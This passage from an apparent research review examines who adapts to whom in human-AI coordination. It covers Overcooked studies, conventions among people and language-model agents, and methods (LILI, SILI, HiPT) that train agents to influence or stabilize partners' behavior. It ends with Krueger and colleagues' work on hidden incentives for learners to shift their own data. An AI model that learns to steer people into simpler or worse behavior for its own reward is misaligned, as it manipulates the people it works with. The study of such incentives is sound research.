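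Agmon and colleagues call the moment where such a choice matters a point of no return. Their algorithm, REACT, finds these points in advance and, at each one, picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward, ignoring the cost of the route. Suppose the unknown teammate is a leader with probability 0.8. Acting as if it is a leader has an expected long-run reward of $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 3.5 = 16.7$ per round, while acting as if it is a follower gives 6.8. When the choice doesn't involve a point of no return, REACT picks the route with the lowest expected cost.

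These traps seem rare. Agmon and colleagues generated 10 million random games for four players with three actions each and considered four types of unknown teammate. Even the most harmful wrong assumption left the team permanently worse off in only 0.7 percent of games, and REACT reduced the highest rate to about 0.2 percent. But random games have many routes from one outcome to another, and Agmon and colleagues warn that the games agents meet in practice may not.

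All of this work assumes that the agent knows the payoffs and at least the rules its teammates might follow. A human who walks counterclockwise out of habit, or who mistakes the agent's clockwise laps for errors, may not follow the agent after any fixed number of laps. In the switching calculation, this lowers $q$ and raises the number of laps the agent needs.

### How quickly people settle

People form conventions with a partner within minutes. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analyzed 83 pairs who played an online game with 12 abstract shapes. In each pair, a director saw which shape was the target and described it in a chat window, and a matcher tried to click on it. Both then saw whether the choice was right. Each pair went through all 12 shapes six times.

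Directors used fewer words in later rounds, and each pair's description of a given shape changed less and less. In the first round, 75 percent of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4 percent did so in the last. Different pairs' descriptions became less alike. Some pairs ended up calling a shape "ghost", while others called the same shape "angel" or "flying".

Early choices had a lasting effect, since 57 percent of the words in the final descriptions had already appeared in the first. But a word was more likely to survive if the director had initially used it for few other shapes, which made it more useful for telling them apart. So people may drift toward conventions that work well, at least when the differences are easy to notice.

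The simulations in *From partners to populations* (2021) show that chance alone can determine which convention a pair adopts. Two simulated players have two words and two objects, and don't know which word goes with which object. On the first trial, the speaker picks a word at random and the listener guesses an object. If the guess is right, both infer the same meaning for the word and quickly converge on it. If it is wrong, they infer conflicting meanings, and their convention depends on later trials. All 1,000 simulated pairs started identical, so only these random choices could lead them to different conventions.

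Changing partners only partly undoes a convention. *From partners to populations* also reports an experiment with 92 people in groups of four, where each person played 16 trials with each of the other three. Speakers went back to longer descriptions when they met a new partner, but these opening descriptions got shorter with each new partner. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words. Practice might explain the shorter openings, but it doesn't easily explain why different groups converged on different words.

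*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) compared shapes that pairs had described repeatedly with control shapes. Listeners got faster at choosing both kinds, but they improved significantly more on the repeated ones, so practice with the task can't explain the whole gain. The pairs' conventions also carried over to new shapes. A convention that has spread to related tasks may be harder to give up, because the pair has to relearn those tasks too.

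### Harmless and costly conventions

Most of the pairs that Hawkins and colleagues studied were close to perfect accuracy by the last round, although they used different labels. Keeping "ghost" when another pair says "angel" is harmless. If both directions round the ring earned 10 points, a switch would still lose $10m$ points and gain nothing, however long the pair had left. Neither case is strictly lock-in, because no better convention exists. Fast and stable agreement in these games is therefore evidence for the loop, but not for the claim that the loop leaves people worse off.

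A convention that was once the best can also stop being the best when the situation changes. *From partners to populations* describes an experiment by Brennan and Clark (1996) in which people first called a shoe "the shoe". When the other objects were shoes too, they needed a more specific name and said "the pennyloafer". The experimenters then brought back the original objects, so "the shoe" would have been enough, but many speakers kept the longer name. Using it took only a little more effort, and changing back might have confused their partners.

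The loss was more serious in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's effort experiments, where large groups fell to the lowest effort. They raised their effort soon after doing so became free, so the cost of raising it first had probably held them back. Habit alone would have kept them at the lowest effort even after that cost was removed. Fixed pairs mostly reached the highest effort, so two people can often avoid an outcome that large groups get stuck in.

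### Committed minorities and language models

A few people who refuse to follow a group's convention can sometimes overturn it. If everyone else in a large kitchen responds to how the whole group behaves, committed clockwise walkers must make up more than 3/8 of the group to overturn a counterclockwise convention in the two-direction game. They must make up more than half if both directions earn the same reward.

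People seem to need less than that. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites Centola and colleagues (2018) for experimental evidence that human conventions have tipping points. It also cites Andreoni and colleagues (2021), who found that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts the critical share for people at 25 percent.

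Short memories could explain part of the difference. Suppose both conventions are equally good, a quarter of the group is committed to the new one, and everyone else copies the majority of the last three people they met. About 16 percent of them will, by chance, have met at least two committed people and will switch. Their switching makes the new convention more common, which makes further switches more likely.

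A human who works with only one agent sees only that agent's behavior, so a committed agent doesn't have to compete with other people's examples. This should make it easier to change a convention in a pair than in a group. But if the human also works with people who walk counterclockwise, the human may go back to doing the same.

Language models can also reach conventions, though apparently not always through the loop described here. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* tested them in a naming game, where agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name from a list of ten. Six models reached a convention at 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The researchers kept records for five of these models, and in all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions. These agents didn't have to adapt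 to one another, because they shared a bias from the start. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

In a further run, six committed agents out of 24 challenged a convention that the whole population had held. Their new name had completely replaced the old one after 162 interactions. This was a single run of one model, which the researchers chose because it reliably converged. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* mentions a 2025 study that also found spontaneous conventions and tipping among language-model agents, but cautions that such agents are inconsistent and biased in social simulations.

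These populations contained no people, so they don't show how a human would adapt to a model's bias. But in the ring kitchen, a bias could set the starting direction, as the crate did. Accidents would start some pairs clockwise and others counterclockwise, whereas a program whose training makes it always start counterclockwise would start every human who adapts to it in the 6-point convention. Pairs with too few laps left to make up the points lost by switching would stay there.

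## What do Overcooked experiments show about who adapts to whom?

In Carroll and colleagues' 2019 experiments on the Coordination Ring layout, some agents accepted only one direction of travel for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Giving way probably made those people more predictable, but the pairs scored lower than pairs with an agent that sometimes followed the human.

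### Training with copies and training with a model of people

The stubborn agents learned without human data. Some trained by self-play, with a copy of themselves as their only partner. Others trained in a population of three agents, where a modified copy of the best agent periodically replaced the worst.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a human-aware agent. For each layout, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people, split the games into two sets and trained an imitation model on each set. One model was the agent's partner during training, and the other stood in for a human in simulated tests.

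The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. Some drop was unavoidable because the simulated human was a weaker player than a trained agent. To see how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test's simulated human. It scored less than the self-play agents did with their own copies, but far more than they did with the simulated human. The simulated human's mistakes therefore explain only part of the drop.

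Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent on all five layouts. The human-aware agent scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

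In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, people scored more with the human-aware agent than with each other. The agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitation model predicted people's behavior poorly. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained the same kind of agent and found a similar pattern when it played with a simulated human. It averaged 113 points in Cramped Room, 200 in Asymmetric Advantages and 112 in Coordination Ring, but only 48 in Forced Coordination and 32 in Counter Circuit.

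Training with a model of people can also teach an agent to leave the work to them. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent human model from the start, the agents often let the model earn the points and never learned to play well. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually introduced the human model. The finished agent still left most of the hard work to its partner from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages.

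### Which side gave way

Carroll and colleagues call their observations of who adapted speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was busy filling the bottom pot. The human-aware agent used both pots.

In Cramped Room, people adapted to the agents. After picking up a soup, agents trained without human data always stepped right and then down, even if someone was standing in the way. People worked this out and kept clear.

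In Coordination Ring, the human-aware agent led in some parts of the task and followed in others. When carrying a plate to a pot, it took the shorter way round even if a human was blocking that route. When carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the human's route. It could not learn that people might adapt to it, because its training partner followed a fixed policy.

### How a rigid agent can still score

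A rigid agent can do well if the human learns its habits. Suppose a pair plays the two-direction game for 50 laps. The human chooses a direction by coin toss at first but may adopt the agent's direction after five laps.

| Agent | Human | Points over 50 laps |
|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | Tosses a coin throughout | 250 |
| Sees the human's direction and follows | Tosses a coin throughout | 400 |
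| Always clockwise | Adopts the agent's direction after five laps | 475 |
| Always counterclockwise | Adopts the agent's direction after five laps | 285 |

With a simulated human who chooses by coin toss and never learns, the rigid clockwise agent scores 150 points less than the agent that follows. With a human who learns, the rigid clockwise agent scores 75 points more than the follower did with the human who never learns. The human who learns cooperates just as much with the rigid counterclockwise agent, but the pair ends up using the worse convention.

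You also can't tell from the total who adapted. Suppose the human always walks clockwise, and the agent picks directions at random for five laps before it learns to walk clockwise too. The pair's expected total is again 475 points.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that this kind of learning explains why the human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Unlike the simulated human, real people could figure out how to get a good result from a rigid agent. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, similarly warn that people can hide an agent's weaknesses by doing the task themselves.

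Carroll and colleagues measured how well several models predicted people's actions. They used cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what the person does. Cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy of the person's actions, given what the model observes, plus a penalty for the model's errors. A low value would therefore mean that people were predictable from what the model observes. But the published figures combine the games with all three types of agent, so we can't tell from them whether people became more predictable with one type than with another.

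### Taking a convention to a new partner

The self-play agents had learned how to make soup and how to make it with a copy of themselves, but only the first is useful with every partner. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) proposed that agents represent the rules of a task separately from the conventions of a partner. Such an agent can keep its knowledge of the task when it meets a new partner, and learn only that partner's conventions. It can also carry a familiar partner's conventions over to a new task. Shih and colleagues tested the idea on a simple choice game, a block-placing task and the card game Hanabi.

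In the kitchen, an agent should remember that a soup needs three onions but be ready to drop its habit of walking counterclockwise. If a new human is equally likely to walk either way, an agent that always walks counterclockwise averages 3 points per lap, 2 fewer than one that always walks clockwise.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well conventions transfer to new partners, using a version of Overcooked with three salad recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen. The players can't talk, and they succeed only if both work on the same recipe. Agents that had trained together succeeded every time, but pairs of agents from different training runs succeeded in only 18.75 percent of cases. Many of these pairs failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe, so the agents must have picked up other habits that only their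 training partners could work with.

### Layouts with incompatible play styles

Some kitchens allow more such incompatibilities than others. Loo and colleagues trained 16 partner programs for each layout, with a bonus for behaving differently from one another, and paired every program with every other. They counted two programs as having the same play style if the pair scored about as well as each program did with a copy of itself.

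Loo and colleagues' programs fell into distinct styles in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. Ahmad and colleagues trained their own population and found distinct styles in the first two layouts but not in Asymmetric Advantages. In both studies, the programs in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring looked more uniform. Both groups suggest that the layouts with more uniform programs are simpler and demand less variety.

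These were all programs, so the result doesn't show how people differ. The definition of style also depends on scores, so two programs that prefer opposite directions count as having the same style if one readily gives way. This may be why Coordination Ring looked uniform here, even though Zhang and colleagues found both clockwise and counterclockwise programs in their own population.

Loo and colleagues counted five styles in Forced Coordination and six in Counter Circuit. If all styles are equally common, an agent needs 2.3 bits of information to identify its partner's style in Forced Coordination and 2.6 bits in Counter Circuit. Influencing the partner could help most in these layouts, because a wrong guess about style does more harm there. Identifying the partner's style could help for the same reason, without changing the partner's behavior.

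### What the influence rewards actually reward

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used only recorded games between people to train agents to influence humans. The agents were trained to maximize the task reward, with no bonus for influence, so changing what the human did next benefited an agent only if it led to a higher score.

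The recordings don't have to contain a complete example of successful influence, because the agent can combine parts of different games. Suppose a player in one recording blocks the counterclockwise route and the partner turns around. In another, two players who both walk clockwise deliver a lot of soup. An agent could learn from these to block the counterclockwise route and then walk clockwise itself.

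Hong and colleagues found that their agents could steer people toward better play, and could influence a person's underlying strategy as well as single actions. This gain comes from changing people's behavior, but a person can adopt a better strategy without becoming less variable. Someone who learns to check which pot is ready, for example, may become more variable.

The influence reward in HiPT, the agent that Loo and colleagues built, is quite different despite its name. HiPT has two levels. A manager picks one of four to six plans and keeps it for 20 to 40 timesteps, while a lower-level policy chooses each move according to the current plan. During training, the manager receives the task reward plus

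$$r^{\text{inf}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a \mid s, z)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ gives the probabilities of the agent's own moves in situation $s$ under plan $z$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives their average over the plans the manager might have picked. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. With two equally likely plans, the reward is 1 bit if one always sends the agent clockwise and the other always counterclockwise, and zero if both always send it clockwise.

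This formula rewards the manager for influencing the rest of the agent and does not include the partner's actions. The reward keeps the plans distinct, so the agent can choose different responses to different partners.

To test the reward, Loo and colleagues trained HiPT with and without it and paired both versions with simulated humans and unfamiliar programs.

| Layout | Simulated human, with / without influence reward | Unfamiliar programs, with / without influence reward |
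|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 157 / 155 | 175 / 175 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 267 / 238 | 267 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 149 / 130 | 129 / 106 |
| Forced Coordination | 51 / 36 | 76 / 80 |
| Counter Circuit | 48 / 21 | 106 / 55 |

The reward roughly doubled the score in Counter Circuit and made almost no difference in Cramped Room. These results fit the idea that distinct plans help most when partners have distinct styles, but the mixed result in Forced Coordination doesn't. The partners followed fixed policies, so they can't have learned new habits from the agent. The agent might still have made their actions more regular by putting them in the same situations more often, but the comparison measured only the score.

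Loo and colleagues also tested HiPT with 72 people. Each played ten rounds, with two different agents per round. Pairs with HiPT averaged 19 points (about one soup) more than pairs with an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which learns a single policy from many self-play partners and their earlier, less skilled versions. They averaged 64 points (about three soups) more than pairs with Carroll and colleagues' type of human-aware agent. No one played with the version of HiPT that lacked the influence reward, so the study doesn't show whether that reward helps when the partner is a person.

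Another part of HiPT's training could affect who adapts to whom. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the agent lost 20 points whenever its partner delivered a soup, which canceled the 20 points it received for the delivery. The penalty encouraged the agent to learn every part of the job, but also to make deliveries itself. People who played with it may have filled pots more often because the agent kept taking the plates, but we can't tell from the reported scores.

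### Agents that infer play styles

Ahmad and colleagues argue that HiPT's plans can still collapse into one, because its lower-level policy learns only from the task reward. Their agent, IAD, gives the lower-level policy a bonus for making the plans different, based on the same divergence HiPT uses to reward its manager for picking a plan that stands out. Neither bonus depends directly on what the partner does.

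The study included 24 people who completed sessions with both agents.

| Layout | Average score with HiPT | Average score with IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

These scores imply gains of 30 to 75 percent, although the paper gives a range of 22 to 47 percent. HiPT may also have been at a disadvantage, because Ahmad and colleagues trained both agents for 10 million steps, while Loo and colleagues had trained HiPT for a billion. In Ahmad and colleagues' simulated tests with unfamiliar programs, HiPT scored below the Fictitious Co-Play agent in four of five layouts, whereas in Loo and colleagues' tests it scored higher in all five. Equal training makes the comparison a fair test of how much each agent can learn in 10 million steps, but a fully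 trained HiPT might do better.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes another agent, PASD. It gets a larger bonus when the situations that arise under a plan are similar, even with different partners, and differ from those under other plans. The bonus is meant to make each plan match a recognizable kind of partner behavior.

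Unlike the bonuses in HiPT and IAD, this one depends on the whole state of the kitchen, including where the partner is and what they are carrying. An agent could earn it by choosing the same plan whenever partners behave alike, or by pushing different partners into the same situations, which would be a form of simplification. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

In the human studies, PASD's average scores match IAD's in all five layouts after rounding, and the HiPT scores match too, even though the PASD study tested a different agent and included 19 people instead of 24. Unless the researchers can explain the match, the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

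Both papers also describe short sessions in which a participant deliberately varied their play, for example by walking clockwise at some times and counterclockwise at others in Coordination Ring. The agent switched plans to match. In the PASD sessions, the human's movements were similar across periods when the same plan was active and differed more between plans. This suggests that the agent was responding to the human, but the same pattern could appear if the agent's plan shaped what the human did. The sessions had no comparison agent, so they can't show whether people became less variable.

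### Training for a wider range of partners

An agent can also prepare for human variation by training with more kinds of partner. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games. The model represents each partner's style as a point in an abstract space, and sampling new points produces partners that combine the recorded styles. The agent plays each training game with a newly sampled partner.

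Eighty people played with nine agents in Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with GAMMA averaged 88 points, compared with 64 for an agent trained directly with the programs whose games GAMMA had learned from. Another version of GAMMA mostly sampled styles close to those in a small set of human games, and it scored 60 percent more than the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43 percent more in Multi-Strategy Counter.

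*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added an adversary that searches the generative model for partners the agent handles badly. The adversary maximizes regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. If a capable partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60. A partner that stands in a corner and scores zero with either has a regret of zero, so the adversary picks the capable one.

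When Chaudhary and colleagues trained an adversary only to minimize the pair's score, it produced partners who stood still in a corner. The agent trained with the regret-based adversary scored higher than the agent trained with this one.

Forty people then played with the regret-trained agent and with agents from five earlier methods. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the regret-trained agent scored 38 percent more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from GAMMA's, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

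These methods make the agent better at responding to varied partners, and their objectives don't reward making the human's behavior more regular. They are the strongest evidence from Overcooked that an agent can raise the joint reward without trying to simplify its partner's behavior. But people may still have changed how they played. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that, because their human data set was small, participants may have had to adapt to strategies the agent had already learned.

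### When both sides adapt

The agents above trained with partners that didn't learn during a game. Biswas and colleagues wanted an agent that could work with partners who adapt to it. Loftin and Oliehoek had shown that this can't be guaranteed without assumptions about how those partners adapt. Their method, NestRL, assumes that adaptation comes in levels. The simplest programs stick to one recipe, and other programs learn to adapt to them by training with them. The final agent then trains with the adaptive programs, whose policies stay fixed during its training.

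This order made the adaptive programs followers and the final agent a leader. The adaptive programs learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5 percent of games. The final agent learned to choose early, committing before its adaptive partner in about 80 percent of games. When it committed first, the partner adopted its recipe 84 percent of the time.

When the agent leads, little uncertainty remains about the partner's choice. A partner who chose evenly among three recipes would have an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the partner follows the agent's choice 84 percent of the time, at most 0.79 bits remain given that choice. The partner can still make different salads in different games, so its action entropy may stay high. The calculation applies only to games where the agent led, and the partners had learned to follow during their own training.

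The agent became less insistent when some partners couldn't make every recipe. It picked up one ingredient and held it while watching the partner's reaction. If the ingredient fitted a recipe the partner could make, the partner typically picked up the matching one after 12 steps, compared with 29 otherwise. When the ingredient didn't fit, the agent switched to a recipe the partner could make in 61 percent of games. Only 21 percent of the games in which it switched succeeded, and none succeeded when it didn't switch.

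When every partner could make every recipe, NestRL succeeded in 82 percent of games with unfamiliar adaptive programs, compared with 63 percent for the same design trained only with fixed partners. When Biswas and colleagues applied the nested training to five other designs, their success rates rose from 35–56 percent to 68–92 percent. Three of them did better than NestRL's own design, though not always by much, so the training order seems to matter more than the agent's design.

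In a study with 25 people, each person played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier method that adapts to its partner during play. Pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of games with NestRL and 52.0 percent with PACE. The delivery rate rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the human. The human could equally have learned to follow the agent, as the adaptive programs did in simulation. The flat results with PACE show that practice alone isn't enough to produce the rise, but an agent that commits early may be easier to learn to follow. The figures on who chose first come from games between programs, so they don't show who adapted to whom when people played.

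### Did people become less variable?

None of the user studies in the table shows that an agent made people less variable and that this raised the score. They mainly report scores or deliveries, and some also report people's opinions of the agents. A few looked at human behavior in more detail, but not in ways that could show this effect.

| Study | People | What the main results include about the variability of human actions |
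|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | How well models predicted actions, averaged over all agents |
| Loo and colleagues, HiPT | 72 | Nothing |
| Liang and colleagues, GAMMA | 80 | Nothing |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Nothing |
| Ahmad and colleagues, IAD | 24 | Examples of movements that accompanied each of the agent's plans |
| Ahmad and colleagues, PASD | 19 | Similarity of movements within and between the agent's plans, without a comparison agent |
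| Biswas and colleagues, NestRL | 25 | Nothing |

Zhang and colleagues found a link between accurate predictions and higher scores, but it doesn't show that playing with the agent changed how predictable anyone was.

The stubborn agents in Coordination Ring remain the most suggestive case of simplification, because people stopped contesting the agent's direction. Someone who has given up walking clockwise has one fewer choice to make and collides with the agent less often. But by then the pair has lost time to collisions, and the human may be taking a longer route to the pot. Carroll and colleagues' scores combine these effects, so we can't tell from them how much the pair gained once the human gave way.

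## Will an agent learn to simplify its partner without being told to?

The stubborn agents in Coordination Ring can't have learned to make people give way, because they trained only with other programs. But an agent could learn to do this on purpose if its partners change their behavior during training and four conditions hold. The agent's actions have to affect what the partner does later. Training has to credit the agent for the rewards of those later rounds. The pair has to earn more reward once the partner's behavior is simpler. And changing the partner has to be easier than predicting the partner as they are.

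Suppose the coin-tossing cook will settle on one direction for good if the agent blocks the other for three laps, which earn nothing. The table shows how high the agent's per-lap discount factor $\gamma$ must be for blocking to raise its total discounted reward in an endless partnership.

| What the agent earns without blocking | Cook settles on clockwise (10 points) | Cook settles on counterclockwise (6 points) |
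|---|---|---|
| 5 points per lap, knowing only the odds | Above 0.79 | Above 0.94 |
| 8 points per lap, foreseeing each toss | Above 0.93 | Never |

If $\gamma$ is zero, later laps don't count and the agent has no reason to block. An agent that can foresee the toss gives up more by blocking, so it needs a higher $\gamma$ for blocking to be worthwhile, and it never gains by making the cook walk counterclockwise. Better prediction therefore weakens the incentive to change the partner, and sometimes removes it.

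Even when all four conditions hold, the agent still has to discover that blocking works. If it blocks at random on one lap in 20, it will block three laps in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts, and blocking for just one or two laps only loses points.

### Influence without a bonus

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, a method for training an agent whose partner changes strategy between rounds in response to what the agent did. LILI summarizes the partner's strategy in eight numbers. A neural network, the encoder, predicts the strategy for the next round from the record of the last one. A second network, the decoder, uses that prediction to reconstruct what happens to the agent in the next round, including its rewards. The agent never observes the partner's true strategy, so the encoder is trained on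 the decoder's errors. The agent's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input and is trained to maximize reward over many rounds, with no bonus for influencing the partner.

In one simulation, the agent had to approach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one small step clockwise if the agent ended the round inside the circle and counterclockwise if it ended outside. LILI learned to end some rounds inside and others outside, so that the target swung back and forth near the agent's starting point. Xie and colleagues describe this as trapping the partner.

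A version of LILI trained to maximize only the current round's reward reached the target accurately every time but didn't trap it. Since this version could already predict the target well, the extra reward from trapping must have come mainly from changing the target's behavior so that the trip was shorter. Trapping also narrowed the partner's range of positions, but the agent learned to confine it because those positions were close. In the other simulations, every strategy was equally good for the agent, and the two versions performed the same.

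Xie and colleagues also found this kind of influence in a competitive game, air hockey on a real table, where LILI defended against a robot that shot away from the last block. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots. It got a bonus for blocks on the left and drew 41 percent of shots there, while a version that looked only one round ahead faced an even spread. LILI was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when their shots were imperfect. The researchers therefore used the one-round version against a human expert, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots.

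### Rewarding the agent for a stable partner

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, made simplification an explicit aim. They argue that an agent may need too many rounds to learn how a partner's strategy changes and how to respond to each version of it. Their method, SILI, adds a bonus for keeping the strategy the same:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}}, \qquad R_{\text{stable}} = -d(z^{j}, z^{j-1})$$

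Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary score, $z^j$ is the strategy the agent infers for round $j$, and $d$ is the distance between two strategies. The weight $\beta$ runs from 0, where only the score counts, to 1, where only stability counts. Wang and colleagues normally set it to 0.5.

SILI infers strategies with an encoder and decoder, as LILI does. The policy receives the last two inferred strategies, because the bonus depends on the difference between them. In most tasks, Wang and colleagues made the encoder sort strategies into a few categories. The agent then loses 1 reward point only when the category changes. They found that this gave a more consistent signal than measuring distances between strategies represented as lists of numbers.

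The bonus rewards a stationary partner rather than one with low action entropy. For example, a cook who always goes to the full pot may vary direction from lap to lap. This reduces the agent's bonus only if the encoder represents each direction as a separate strategy, rather than representing the rule as the strategy. The bonus also stays the same when the partner's strategy changes but the encoder doesn't detect it.

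Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, four of them versions of the circle game.

| Task | The partner's strategy | What keeps the strategy from changing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a hidden partner on a circle (four versions) | Its position | The agent ends the round outside the circle |
| Pass a slower car | The lane it merges into | The agent moves into the left lane early enough |
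| Move a robot arm to the partner's chosen goal | Which of three goals it chooses | The arm ends the round above a certain height |
| Reach a goal that a speaker names | The code that links messages to goals | The agent goes near the speaker |

In the driving task, the other car moves to the right lane in the next round if the agent passes on the left early enough. Otherwise, it cuts into the lane the agent last used. SILI learned to pass on the left and was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

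### When is stabilizing worth it?

Wang and colleagues also trained an agent, Oracle, that could see the partner's true strategy. In the circle game with three positions and in the robot arm task, Oracle did not stabilize its partner, yet it scored about as well as SILI. Stabilizing therefore helped in these tasks only because SILI could not see the partner's strategy.

SILI did much better than Oracle in the speaker-listener task. Oracle could see which code the speaker was using but still had to learn what each message meant under each code. With three messages that each stand for a different goal, there are six possible codes and 18 combinations of code and message to learn. If the code is stable, there are only three meanings to learn. This is the clearest case in these experiments where changing the partner was easier than learning to respond to it, even for an agent that knew the partner's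 strategy.

LILI also found this solution around round 1,250 and began to keep the speaker's code stable, but it stopped because the detour to the speaker lowered its task reward. SILI had learned to stabilize the speaker by around round 250 and kept doing so, because its bonus made up for the detour until it had learned the code. Without a bonus, LILI had to keep taking the detour despite the lower reward before it could benefit. The comparison somewhat favors SILI, though, because in this task its bonus used direct information about when the code changed instead of an inference.

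Wang and colleagues also varied $\beta$ in the circle game with three positions. With $\beta$ below 0.4, the agent didn't learn to stabilize its partner. It did best with $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.8, and neglected the task at higher values. So the task reward alone was not enough to teach the agent to stabilize its partner, even though doing so would have raised that reward. LILI had trapped its target in a similar game without a bonus. One possible reason is that LILI's target moved in small steps, which may be easier to learn to steer than jumps between separate positions.

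The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent in the two-direction game can foresee each toss of the coin-tossing cook and treats each direction as a strategy. The agent averages 8 points per lap, and the cook changes direction on half the laps, so the agent's total is $8(1-\beta) - 0.5\beta$. With a cook who always walks counterclockwise, the total is $6(1-\beta)$. The agent therefore prefers the worse but steadier partner when $\beta$ is above 0.8. If the game paid 1 point and 0.6 points instead of 10 and 6, that threshold would be about 0.29.

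Wang and colleagues give a condition under which stabilizing shouldn't lower the task reward in the long run. There has to be a stable strategy $z^k$ that is worth at least as much as any other:

$$V^*(s_1, z^k) \ge V^*(s_1, z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

$V^*$ is the most the agent can earn from the starting situation $s_1$ against a given partner strategy. In the two-direction game, only clockwise meets this condition. In most of the paper's tasks, all strategies were equally valuable, so the agent lost nothing by settling on whichever one it could keep stable.

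The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one version of the circle game, the agent started close to two positions where the partner wouldn't stay and farther from one where it would. The distant position was worth less to an agent that knew where the partner was, so it appears to fail the condition. But SILI stabilized the partner there and outscored the other learning methods, which kept pursuing the nearby positions.

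Every partner in these experiments followed a script, and the researchers had written each script so that some action by the agent would stabilize the partner's behavior. No humans took part. People may not follow such simple rules, or may change their rules once they notice what the agent is doing.

Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, later compared their own method with SILI in a study with people. In each of 35 rounds, a robot pushed four colored blocks different distances toward a person, who stacked them into a tower. The robot's score depended on how closely the tower matched a design that only the robot knew. The researchers asked the 18 participants to follow one of three rules, such as building from the top down.

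SILI's rewards fluctuated, while RILI learned to get people to build the right tower within the 35 rounds. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so people had little to guide them and built random towers. SILI thus left its partners with more unstructured variation, even though it was trained with a stability bonus. This isn't a general test of stabilization, because SILI assumes that every partner reacts by the same rule, and RILI was designed for partners with different rules. Parekh and colleagues also measured the robot's score, not how much the towers varied.

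### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish what would benefit an agent from what it learns. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to show that behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner does so. The "shift" in the title is a change in the learner's data that the learner causes, for example by changing the people it makes predictions about.

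In the kitchen, the incentive to block one way is present if blocking would raise the pair's total reward over the whole partnership. Training with a $\gamma$ of zero should hide this incentive. A higher $\gamma$ can reveal it, but an agent that never happens to block three laps in a row still won't pursue it.

Krueger and colleagues designed a test for whether a training method reveals such an incentive. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both is best if the learner ignores how its predictions affect later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly.

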